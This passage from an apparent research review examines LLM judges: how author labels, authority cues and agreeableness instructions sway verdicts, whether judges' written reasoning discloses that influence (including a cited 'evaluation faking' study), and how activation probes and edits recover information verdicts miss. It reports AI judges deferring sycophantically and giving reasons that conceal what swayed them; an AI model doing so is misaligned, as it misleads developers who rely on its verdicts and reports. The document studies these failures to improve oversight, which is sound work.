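| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) | 25 (0%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) | 11 (0%) |

GPT-4o and Gemini were least affected overall. An author's gender and ethnicity had little effect on any of the six judges, and the shifts for stories were at most 8 points, in no consistent direction. Age had a moderate effect, and judges favoured older authors. These are older models, so current judges may behave differently.

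Some of the labels might be reasonable evidence. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, and a judge that can't check a claim has some reason to trust an expert. This reasoning is weaker for stories, because the judge can assess a story's quality by reading it. Yet the average shift, ignoring direction, was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18).

A policy can't choose the labels that a developer's software adds. It could learn to claim expertise inside its answers, but the experiment didn't test whether such claims influence the judge as much as labels do.

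### Whether written reasons disclose the influence

The bracketed figures above suggest that judges usually don't mention what swayed them. If they did, developers could discard the affected verdicts. On factual questions, the recency label shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points, and GPT-4o never mentioned it. On the same questions, Gemma and Qwen mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but it swayed them about as much as it swayed GPT-4o.

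Judges also mentioned labels that had no apparent effect. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen in 46%, but their verdicts shifted by only 0 and 3 points respectively. Whether a judge mentions a label is therefore poor evidence of whether the label influenced its verdict.

The format partly explains this. The prompt listed the chosen answer before the reason, so a judge following that order would explain its choice only after making it. DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because it reasons before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched its reasoning for words related to retraining, deployment or other consequences, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. An exact zero is surprising, because their list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production" that could easily come up when discussing harmful instructions. The search may have missed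 some of the reasoning. Even if the result is right, it shows only that the model didn't write about the consequences. The paper calls this "evaluation faking", but leaving the consequences out isn't evidence that the model intended to deceive.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning more closely, in models that answered questions rather than judging answers. Some prompts included a wrong suggestion from the user or from "a Stanford professor". Six models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how often three of them abandoned a correct answer for the professor's suggestion.

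| Model | Answering directly | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced deference in most of the models but increased it in Claude. The reduction broadly agrees with *Jagged Judges*, in which reasoning judges performed better. Because the effect differs between models, a developer should check it for the particular judge.

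The reasoning gave little sign of the influence. In three smaller models, its length, sentence structure and emotional tone barely changed when the prompt contained a suggestion. When a model followed the suggestion in a direct answer but not after reasoning, the reasoning usually didn't mention the suggestion or show extra attention to it.

When a model followed a wrong suggestion on a factual question, its reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the suggested one. Invented facts and faulty calculations were less common. On questions with no right answer, the reasoning often listed only the advantages of the suggested option. Developers may therefore learn more by checking whether a judge's verdict follows from its reasons than by looking for an admission that the suggestion influenced it. This check would catch abrupt changes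 but could miss one-sided arguments, because their conclusions can follow from the reasons given.

### Instructions to be agreeable

One experiment seems to show that sycophancy hardly matters in a judge. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had models debate multiple-choice questions before a judge, which then chose one debater's answer. The system prompt set the judge's agreeableness at one of eight levels, from a troublemaker who readily disagrees to a peacemaker who puts harmony first. Accuracy barely changed across these levels and, for example, stayed at around 86–87% in debates between Llama and Qwen models on common-sense questions.

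This is some evidence that judges can perform steadily under quite different instructions. But an instruction to agree gives a judge little direction when two debaters disagree, because siding with one means opposing the other. In the experiments with larger effects, it was clear what someone wanted or who would benefit.

Overall accuracy may also hide changes in the disputed cases. If the debaters disagreed on a tenth of the questions, a fall in the judge's accuracy on those from 60% to 50% would lower overall accuracy by only one point. When two Qwen debaters did disagree on common-sense questions and one of them was right, the judge chose wrongly 41% of the time.

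Yao and colleagues also found that judges with higher sycophancy scores settled more disputes wrongly, with a correlation of 0.64. GPT-5-mini assigned the scores, and its instructions described sycophancy partly as putting agreement ahead of "correct judgment". It may therefore have given some judges high scores because they were wrong, which would inflate the correlation.

### Sycophancy of the judge and a taste for sycophantic answers

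"Sycophancy" can describe two different faults in a judge. The judge may shift its assessment towards what someone appears to want, or it may give sycophantic answers higher scores even when nobody is trying to influence it.

Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer warmly agrees and another politely corrects the mistake. A judge might reach the same verdict, preferring the first answer, for either of two reasons. The user's confidence may have led it to treat the claim as true, or it may treat the claim as false but rate agreement as better service.

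A developer could distinguish deference to the user from a preference for agreement by leaving the conversation in the prompt and asking the judge whether the claim is true. If the judge's answer changes to match the user's opinion, it is deferring. If it answers that the claim is false but still picks the agreeable response, it is favouring agreement.

The experiments in this section mostly concern deference, or sensitivity to labels, and none directly tests a preference for flattery. The social harmony instructions in Meta's reward experiment encouraged such a preference. Sharma and colleagues' finding that a reward model often scored agreement above correction could reflect either deference or a preference for flattery. Yao and colleagues use "sycophancy" differently, for judges that echo a polished or confident answer without assessing it.

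Rewarding flattery and giving in to objections are faults that can occur separately in a judge. A judge that follows social harmony instructions might reward flattery every time but still pass a test like the one in *Jagged Judges*, because it ignores every objection to its verdicts. Another might score flattery low at first but give in as soon as someone objects.

The two faults also call for different remedies. Developers can reduce deference by removing opinions, consequences and author labels from the judge's prompt. If the judge favours flattery, they need to change the grading standard, for instance by stating that correctness matters more than agreement. They could also have the judge check the facts in a separate prompt that leaves out the user's opinion, then supply the result when it grades the whole answer. This would give the judge the right information, but the grading instructions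 would still have to specify how much it should count.

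## Experiments that read the judge's internal activations

Changing a judge's prompt can't settle whether the judge represents the right answer when it gives the wrong verdict. Several teams have therefore fitted probes to judges' activations and compared the probes' predictions with the judges' verdicts.

On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the verdicts of 50 models matched human labels 46% of the time, while probes of the same models' activations matched them 85% of the time. But the probes were trained on human labels, so some of their accuracy may have come from the labels rather than the judges.

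### Fitting a probe to a judge

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, adapted the contrast pairs that Burns and colleagues used for contrast-consistent search. They take two copies of a prompt containing two answers and end one with a statement such as "the more coherent summary is Choice 1" and the other with the same statement for Choice 2. They save the activation vector of the last token, "1" or "2". As in contrast-consistent search, they centre the "1" vectors and the "2" vectors separately to remove the constant difference between the two tokens.

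For each pair of answers, they then subtract the centred "2" vector from the centred "1" vector, which removes most of what the two copies share, such as the topic. The difference should still include any sign of which statement fits the judge's own assessment.

In a simplified example where each vector has only two numbers, the differences for four pairs of answers might be (5.0, 1.2), (5.1, 0.8), (4.9, −1.1) and (5.0, −0.9) before centring. The first number is always about 5 because it reflects only which token came last. Centring subtracts the average, (5.0, 0), and leaves (0, 1.2), (0.1, 0.8), (−0.1, −1.1) and (0, −0.9). The second number now separates the first two pairs from the last two.

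If researchers have labels, they can fit an ordinary probe to these differences by logistic regression, a standard method for choosing the weights. If they don't, they can use the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. In the example, that is almost exactly the second number. This unsupervised probe works only if the judge's assessment is the largest source of variation left after centring, and researchers still have to decide which end of the direction means "first answer better".

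### Probes against prompting and fine-tuning

Maiya's team tested 15 models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. Three of their six main datasets contain human ratings of summaries or stories for qualities such as coherence. The other three test common sense, for instance through choosing the ending that suits a short story. The team scored every method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

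The first test used MT-Bench, where both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 and beat the judges' prompted verdicts. Those verdicts were averaged over both orders of the answers, so prompting and probing each took two runs of the model per pair. On the six datasets, the unsupervised probes beat prompting in every case except the smallest Qwen model. An unsupervised probe on a small model usually also beat prompting a much larger model from the same family.

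Supervised probes, which the team fitted to 5,000 labelled examples, did better still. The team also fine-tuned the three Gemma models on the same number of examples, both fully and with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The probes beat both kinds of fine-tuning at every model size, by more on text quality than on common sense. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when there are enough labels, since it can change far more of the model.

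They also fitted probes to Llama 3.1 70B on one dataset at a time and tested each probe on the other five. The table gives the range of F1 scores on each test dataset across the probes fitted on the other datasets.

| Test dataset | Supervised probes | Unsupervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (summaries) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.77 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.58–0.77 | 0.76 |
| HANNA (stories) | 0.59–0.71 | 0.70–0.71 |
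| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.71–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| MCTACO (common sense about time) | 0.67–0.96 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.62–0.77 | 0.78 |

The choice of training dataset made almost no difference for the unsupervised probes. The method evidently finds nearly the same direction whether the texts are news summaries or stories, while the supervised probes also learn details specific to their own dataset.

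It is less clear what that direction represents. The activations come from the token that names a choice, after the judge has processed it. Maiya's team suggest that the probe may detect a model's belief in "its own utterances", which could mean that it detects whether "1" or "2" is, for the judge, a fitting end to the sentence. If so, the probe measures the judge's ordinary preference at a different point, and its advantage shows that judges are better at assessing a stated choice than at making one.

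The team also tested whether judges rely on these directions. While a judge compared MT-Bench answers, they removed the probe's direction from its activations after every layer. Across five models and both kinds of probe, F1 changed by between −0.01 and +0.03. If the judges had relied on that direction to reach their verdicts, removing it should have lowered F1. A judge may hold the same information in several directions, in which case removing one would change little, but the result is still evidence that the judges don't use the probe's direction to reach their verdicts.

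### When the worse answer looks better

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Opening LLM Judges*, with 50 judges and eight benchmarks of paired answers. Their main test is the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer follows the user's instructions and the other only looks better. The answer that follows the instructions is usually the shorter one.

One probe relies on the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This gives a provisional verdict for every layer, and the probe learns how much weight to give each one. For a judge with 40 layers, it has only 41 adjustable numbers. The other probe uses the activations directly, compressed to 48 numbers. Both probes average the activations from the two orders of the answers to cancel position bias.

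| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict, both orders averaged | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the layers' provisional verdicts | 0.758 |
| Probe on activations | 0.846 |
| Probe on activations, surface features removed | 0.686 |
| The same, fitted to shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Averaging over both answer orders lowered accuracy, because position bias had been hiding part of the judges' preference for long answers. The same judges had a median accuracy of 0.89 on LLMBar's easier part, so they could follow the task when the answers' appearance didn't mislead them.

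The rule "choose the shorter answer" scores almost 0.80 here, so a probe could do well just by using information about length in the activations. To test this, the researchers measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. They removed from the activations whatever these features could predict and fitted the probe to the remainder. Its accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686, but for all 50 judges it still beat the version with shuffled labels. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482.

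So roughly half of the probe's advantage over chance remained after the correction. The true share could be lower, because the correction covers only the nine features and a probe might still use something else, such as tone. It could also be higher, because where shorter answers are usually better, removing everything that varies with length also removes some information about quality.

### Eight benchmarks and a warning sign

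The next table gives average accuracy over the 50 judges on all eight benchmarks. The "length only" column shows how well a small classifier predicts the human label from the answers' lengths alone.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe on provisional verdicts | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
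| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The probe on provisional verdicts beat the one-order verdict on every benchmark, by 0.117 on average, and the average gain was positive in all 21 model families. But a developer can close part of that gap without any labels by averaging the verdict over both orders. On the last four benchmarks, neither probe beat the order-averaged verdict by more than 0.04, and on HH-RLHF both did worse.

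Mukherjee and Sitaram propose using the length-only score to tell in advance whether a probe is worth fitting. Across the eight benchmarks, the score's rank correlation with the probe's gain over the one-order verdict is 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. As a rule of thumb, they suggest reading activations when length alone predicts at least 75% of labels.

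This works as practical advice, but it doesn't help show that judges have hidden knowledge. A probe that had learned only the answers' lengths would also gain most on the benchmarks where length predicts the label. The length-only classifier even beats the probe on provisional verdicts on the two benchmarks where length matters most, scoring 0.80 against 0.758 on LLMBar and 0.96 against 0.840 on RewardBench 2. The probe on activations beats the length-only classifier on LLMBar but not on RewardBench 2. The length-only classifier would make a poor judge elsewhere, as the researchers note, since it drops to chance on JudgeBench, but the probe barely beats chance there too.

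### Edits that change the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the activations of 41 judges to find where a verdict forms. They ran a judge on a pair of answers, then on the same pair in the opposite order. They copied the activations at the verdict position in one layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the verdict flipped, the copied activations were enough to determine it.

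In the median judge, copying first flipped the verdict 58% of the way through the network, while the logit lens first showed the final verdict at 91%. Copying worked at an earlier layer than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. The depths are approximate because the team tried only ten layers and 8 to 12 pairs per judge, but they suggest that middle layers hold information that later layers use to form the verdict, in a form that can't yet be read with the lens.

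Other edits targeted biases. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, reduced position bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%. To reduce length bias, the researchers removed a direction in the activations that carried it, which changed their measure of the bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

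Removing the length direction left agreement with human labels unchanged. This doesn't fit the simplest explanation of the gap, which is that a judge represents which answer is better but its bias toward length overrides that information. If that were so, removing the bias should have increased agreement, at least where the longer answer is worse. The information that a probe finds may instead lie in a part of the activations that has little effect on the verdict.

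Editing the activations changed the verdict, which shows that they causally influence it. But an edit may flip a verdict without involving the information that the probe detects, because activations copied from a swapped run differ in position as well as in content. The researchers also found no relation between how early a judge's verdict could be changed and how much a probe improved on it (a correlation of 0.06). They state that they have shown that the information can be decoded and that the activations influence the verdict, but not that the judge uses this information to reach its verdict.

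Direct logit attribution, a more common shortcut for finding the important components, agreed only weakly with the edits (correlation 0.31). It measures only what each component adds directly to the output, but 82% of the bias effect passed through other components first, so the shortcut can miss components that matter.

### Cheaper repairs, fine-tuning and preference training

In a comparison using 256 human labels, six judges and four benchmarks, the ordinary verdict was right 56.8% of the time. Accuracy was 58.1% with a majority vote over five sampled verdicts, 60.0% with averaging over both response orders, and 61.7% with a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. The probe reached 68.2%, but its whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it did slightly worse than the other methods.

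This comparison favours the probe because voting and order-averaging cannot use labels. A fairer baseline would use the same 256 labels to fit a correction to the verdict's probability based on the lengths of the two answers.

Probes have had mixed results against fine-tuning, which also uses labels. With 256 labels, four judges and three benchmarks, LoRA raised average accuracy from 0.550 to 0.724, while the probe reached 0.634. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe scored 0.592, below the 0.667 of the judge's original verdict. With 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge, however, the probe scored 0.753 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.700 for the original judge and 0.659 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mainly taught the judge to answer in the expected format, and it lowered accuracy on safety questions from 0.716 to 0.569. The researchers used standard settings and didn't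 tune them, so they don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning done well. The 256-label result conflicts with the finding of Maiya's team that probes beat LoRA at every size, so the better method seems to depend on the task and the training setup.

The experiment closest to AI feedback used the probe to label training data. The researchers labelled the same pool of answer pairs three times, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on the same judge, and human preferences. They trained a small policy on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. The table shows how well the policies agreed with human preferences on held-out pairs.

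| Data and policy size | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, 1.5 billion | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, 3 billion | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5 billion, another judge | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, 3 billion | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

In the first row, probe labels closed about 90% of the gap between verdict labels and human labels. The judge was the same and only the way of reading it changed, so the policy learned from whichever labels the developer took from the judge. The gains on RewardBench 2 are small, and a repeat of the experiment in the last row showed no difference between verdict and probe labels.

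It is less certain what the policies in the first row learned. The LLMBar test had 80 pairs, so its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The policy trained on probe labels scored 0.787 and the one trained on human labels scored 0.825, but always preferring the shorter answer scores 0.799. Both policies may therefore have learned mainly to prefer shorter answers. A test on pairs balanced for length would show whether they learned anything more.

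### Scoring one answer at a time

When a judge scores a single answer, neither answer order nor a longer competing answer can affect the score. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore predicted that a probe wouldn't help with single answers, and tested this on two sets of human-scored answers in Indian languages. The judges' own scores had an average correlation with human scores of −0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other. The probes had correlations of 0.017 and −0.053.

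The prediction held, but the test was weak. The judges' scores were unrelated to the human ones, so the judges may have had no useful information about these answers. Judges sometimes do better on this kind of material. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, also used two benchmarks in Indian languages and found that judges reached 58–66% of the level of agreement among people on subjective criteria.

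Three other methods did improve on single-answer scores. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, introduced LAGER, which combines scores from all the layers of a judge. At every layer, the method computes a logit for each possible score, which is the raw number that the model would turn into a probability. It then adds the layers together:

combined logit for score s = w₁ × logit₁(s) + w₂ × logit₂(s) + … + w_L × logit_L(s)

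Here L is the number of layers and each w is a layer's weight. LAGER turns the combined logits into probabilities and computes the expected score, as direct RLAIF does with the final layer alone. On three benchmarks, it improved agreement with human scores by up to 7.5% over the best alternative. Scores from the middle and upper layers often matched human scores better than those from the last layer.

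LAGER matters here because it can work without human labels. As *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) notes, LAGER's released code either weights all layers equally or tunes the weights on 1,000 labelled items. With equal weights, the information the method finds cannot come from human labels. But Lai and colleagues found that tuning the weights raised the correlation with human scores by up to 0.10, and that taking the expected score instead of the most likely one raised it by up to 0.17. Expected scores need only the judge's output probabilities, so much of the improvement can come from using the probabilities of all the possible scores.

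*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) points to a similar conclusion. It describes three ways of scoring an answer without sampling a rating, which the team calls *Latent Judges*. One takes the expected rating from the token probabilities, one asks whether the answer is good and uses the probability of "yes", and one fits a probe to the activations at the point where the rating would appear. The team wanted steadier scores because sampled ratings vary from run to run and bunch near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two answers in another 42.5%.

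The next table shows how often each method scored the preferred answer higher, averaged over ten benchmarks.

| Judge | Rating from 1 to 10 | Expected rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | failed | 0.07 | 0.73 |

For Phi-4, the expected rating performed as well as the probe, and for Qwen3 a yes-or-no question did. In both cases, the judge's output probabilities also contained the information the probe recovered, provided the developer used the right prompt. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, couldn't follow the new prompts, so only the probe improved on its ordinary ratings. Probes were worse at matching human scores on a scale. Phi-4's probe had an average correlation of about 0.47 with reference scores, compared with 0.59 for the model's ordinary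 ratings.

Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without any preference labels, by treating answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad. These probes did about as well on pairs of answers as probes trained on labelled preferences. Human labels therefore aren't essential, although such a probe could learn to recognise the style of stronger models.

The third method, INSPECTOR, uses small models to imitate a large judge. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer mathematics and science questions and had DeepSeek-V3 rate the reasoning from 1 to 5 on logic, factual accuracy and three other qualities. They then fitted probes to four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict those ratings. The probes reached F1 scores of 80–90% at separating high ratings from low ones, and about 50–60% at predicting the exact rating.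 On most tasks, the probes beat prompting the same small models by more than 20 points.

The team concludes that small models contain the knowledge needed to evaluate reasoning but fail to express it. Because the probes were trained to match DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, a high score shows only that the small models' activations can predict those verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If DeepSeek overrated confident solutions, a good probe would learn to do the same. The method may still be useful, since training another model on examples chosen with a probe worked about as well as training it on examples chosen by DeepSeek.

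### Predicting order flips

Order flips, where a judge changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped, allow a cleaner test because the labels come from the judge's own behaviour. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small judges on 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders and recorded which verdicts changed. They then fitted probes to predict these flips from activations in the first order only, taken just before the verdict.

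The baseline used everything they could measure without activations: the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the answers' lengths and the judge's choice. The table gives the chance that each method rates a random pair that flips as riskier than a random pair that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the same probes' scores on MT-Bench with no further fitting.

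| Judge | Pairs that flip | Baseline | Probe | Probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The activations therefore contain information about the verdict's stability that a simple classifier can't recover from the outputs. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain the flips, because repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47.

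This could let developers run the second order only on risky pairs, but Shaik and colleagues haven't tested how much work that would save. The result also doesn't show that a judge represents the better answer when its verdict flips. The first verdict was right 47–51% of the time on pairs that flipped, compared with 60–69% on stable pairs. The probe may be detecting that the judge has no clear preference, in which case there would be no hidden verdict to recover.

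### From a successful probe to knowledge

A probe that is more accurate than the judge's verdicts on new pairs doesn't prove that the judge internally represented which answer was better. The probe may have learned from the labels that a feature such as length goes with quality, a link the judge may not have made. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it breaks every link between labels and features, so a probe that relies on length will also fall to chance. A better control would fit the same kind of probe to a model that hasn't been asked to judge, or to a simple numerical summary of the text. If that probe did equally well, the original probe's success would be little evidence about the judge.

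Evidence on whether probes transfer to new datasets is mixed. A probe for knowledge of quality should work on pairs unlike those it learned from, and the unsupervised probes from Maiya's team did. The team also found that probes fitted to ordinary LLMBar pairs lost less accuracy than prompting did on nearly all of the adversarial ones. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram moved a probe from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, performance dropped by 0.29, and in a test on eight held-out benchmarks, probes beat the verdict on only one. Combining training data from many datasets added just 0.03. A probe trained on 49 judges did transfer to a new judge on LLMBar, improving on that judge's verdict by 0.08, but it didn't help on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2.

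These results suggest that the large gains on LLMBar depend heavily on LLMBar's own labels. The unsupervised results are better evidence that judges represent more than their verdicts show, but those gains are smaller, and the direction that produces them may be another measure of the judge's preference.

The choice of labels also limits what a probe can find. On MT-Bench, the activation probe agreed with the human labels 75.6% of the time, while people agreed with one another 64.6% of the time. A probe can exceed the human agreement rate because it can learn the preferences people share and ignore individual disagreements. But if people tend to prefer confident answers, the probe will learn that preference too. It then resembles the human simulator from the vault problem, which answers as a person would and makes the same mistakes.

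A developer who only wants better labels can use a probe that works, whether or not the information it detects affects the judge's verdicts. Whether it does matters more for explaining bad verdicts. If the information normally affects the verdict but some cue in the prompt interferes, a better prompt might solve the problem. If the information never affects the verdict, the developer would have to keep the probe or retrain the judge. The best direct evidence so far comes from removing the directions that probes found, and it suggests that the judges didn't depend on those particular directions.

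The choice of models also limits these experiments. Outside researchers can read activations only in models whose weights are public, so none of the experiments covers the leading closed models. Most of the judges are also small. The order-flip experiment used no model above 8 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges chose the right answer on JudgeBench only 51.6% of the time. Weak judges may have more trouble turning information into a verdict, and Maiya's team expect the gap to narrow as models get better at following instructions. However, Lai's team found that LAGER's gains grew with size in the Qwen2.5 family, up to 72 billion parameters.

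### Judges that reason first

Most of these experiments read a verdict that the judge gives straight away, whereas many current judges write out their reasoning first. The 50 judges in *Opening LLM Judges* do include four models trained to reason at length, three of them versions of DeepSeek-R1. The average gain from a probe was positive for every model family, including DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 came first when the researchers ranked judges by their probes, but not when they ranked them by their verdicts. The JudgeBench ranking is unstable because the leading judges were nearly tied. The paper doesn't compare the reasoning models with the rest as a group.

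It also estimates that judges settle on a verdict before writing their reasoning about 80% of the time, but gives no figures for individual models. If that holds for stronger reasoning judges, activations from before the reasoning would predict most verdicts. Lai and colleagues report that LAGER without reasoning matched or beat methods that had the judge reason first, which fits the idea that the activations already contain some of what reasoning brings out. In the order-flip experiment, the judges wrote brief reasons before their verdicts, but the researchers had switched off the Qwen3 models' longer thinking mode.

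A judge that reasons in writing can also express knowledge that its verdict doesn't reflect. If it writes that a proof contains a sign error and then picks that proof anyway, the developer can find the problem by reading the text. A probe would add information only where the judge's activations represent the error but its reasoning never mentions it. To find such cases, researchers would need to compare, on the same pairs, what a probe detects before the judge starts to reason, what the judge writes in its reasoning, and which answer it picks.

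## Evidence about moral values rather than correctness and quality

Most of the probes described so far learned from labels for correctness, instruction-following or text quality. Judges in AI feedback also apply principles about harm, fairness and respect, and many of those verdicts can't be checked against an agreed answer. Young's formal model assumes a single direction for true value, but experiments on moral judgments suggest that the representations in language models are more complicated.

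### Moral labels that predict one another

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether pretrained models can label moral claims without help from human labels. They used internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the search method that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced and that failed on the invented preference for poems about the sun. ICM doesn't read activations. It uses the probabilities that the model outputs for "True" and "False" after each claim:

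1. Collect unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and label a few of them at random.
2. Pick a claim and propose a label for it, with the claims labelled so far in the prompt.
3. Look for contradictions, such as labels that make A better than B and also B better than A, and repair them.
4. Score the whole set of labels, and keep the change if the score improves. Sometimes keep a change that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
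5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels if desired.

In outline, the score is

sum over claims of log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

Suppose the set has ten everyday claims. If the labels follow ordinary morality, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other nine, for a total score of 10 × log 0.9 = −1.05. If the labels are haphazard, each might get 0.5, for a total of −6.93. The search favours higher scores, so it moves towards labels that follow ordinary morality.

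The team tested ICM on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 2,024 judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time for every model. With prompting alone, Llama 3.1 8B barely beat guessing and the 70B version scored about 75%. ICM also beat chat versions of the models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels.

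A second test used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. Accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 65% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% for Mistral 7B. The gains were smallest on utilitarian items, where accuracy rose from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral. Each of these items pairs two experiences, and the task is to pick the more pleasant one. In one pair, a little brother either giggles through a game of hide and seek or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but this example needs little weighing. The items may be harder because they require guessing what other people would enjoy more.

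The third test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, and counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a group's rights. Errors averaged 11.97% for pretrained models, 9.85% for chat models and 4.1% with ICM. They were much rarer when the statements used "should have" a right instead of "has" a right, so some of the apparent bias may come from models reading "has" as a description of the world as it is. ICM also has a built-in advantage on this test, because the expected answer for each right is the same for all 213 groups and uniform labels are easy to predict from one another.

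These results are good evidence that ordinary prompting leaves out moral information that the models can express. Since ICM works from output probabilities, this is the part of the expression loss that better prompting could recover. But ambiguous items had been removed from ETHICS, leaving those on which, for example, four out of five raters agreed. The score is less able to distinguish between sets of labels when the claims are contested. If a model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in both a consistently liberal set and a consistently conservative one, both sets score −1.05. Any slight leaning in the model, or the random starting labels, would then determine which set the search finds. And because ICM looks for the most coherent labels, their coherence can't show that the model had coherent values beforehand.

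Alizadeh and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which judged 71.3–75.4% of held-out moral claims correctly. This was close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels.

### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models get some of their values from the pretrained language models they are built on. The researchers studied ten leading reward models with public weights, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest,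 and the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

To go beyond single words, the team used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 questions about the worst thing, as expected if the ranks reflect approval. Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to Gemma-based models. Their ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

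Differences on other values are less certain. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same direction whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing. This looks more like a difference in how readily the models produce certain words than in their values.

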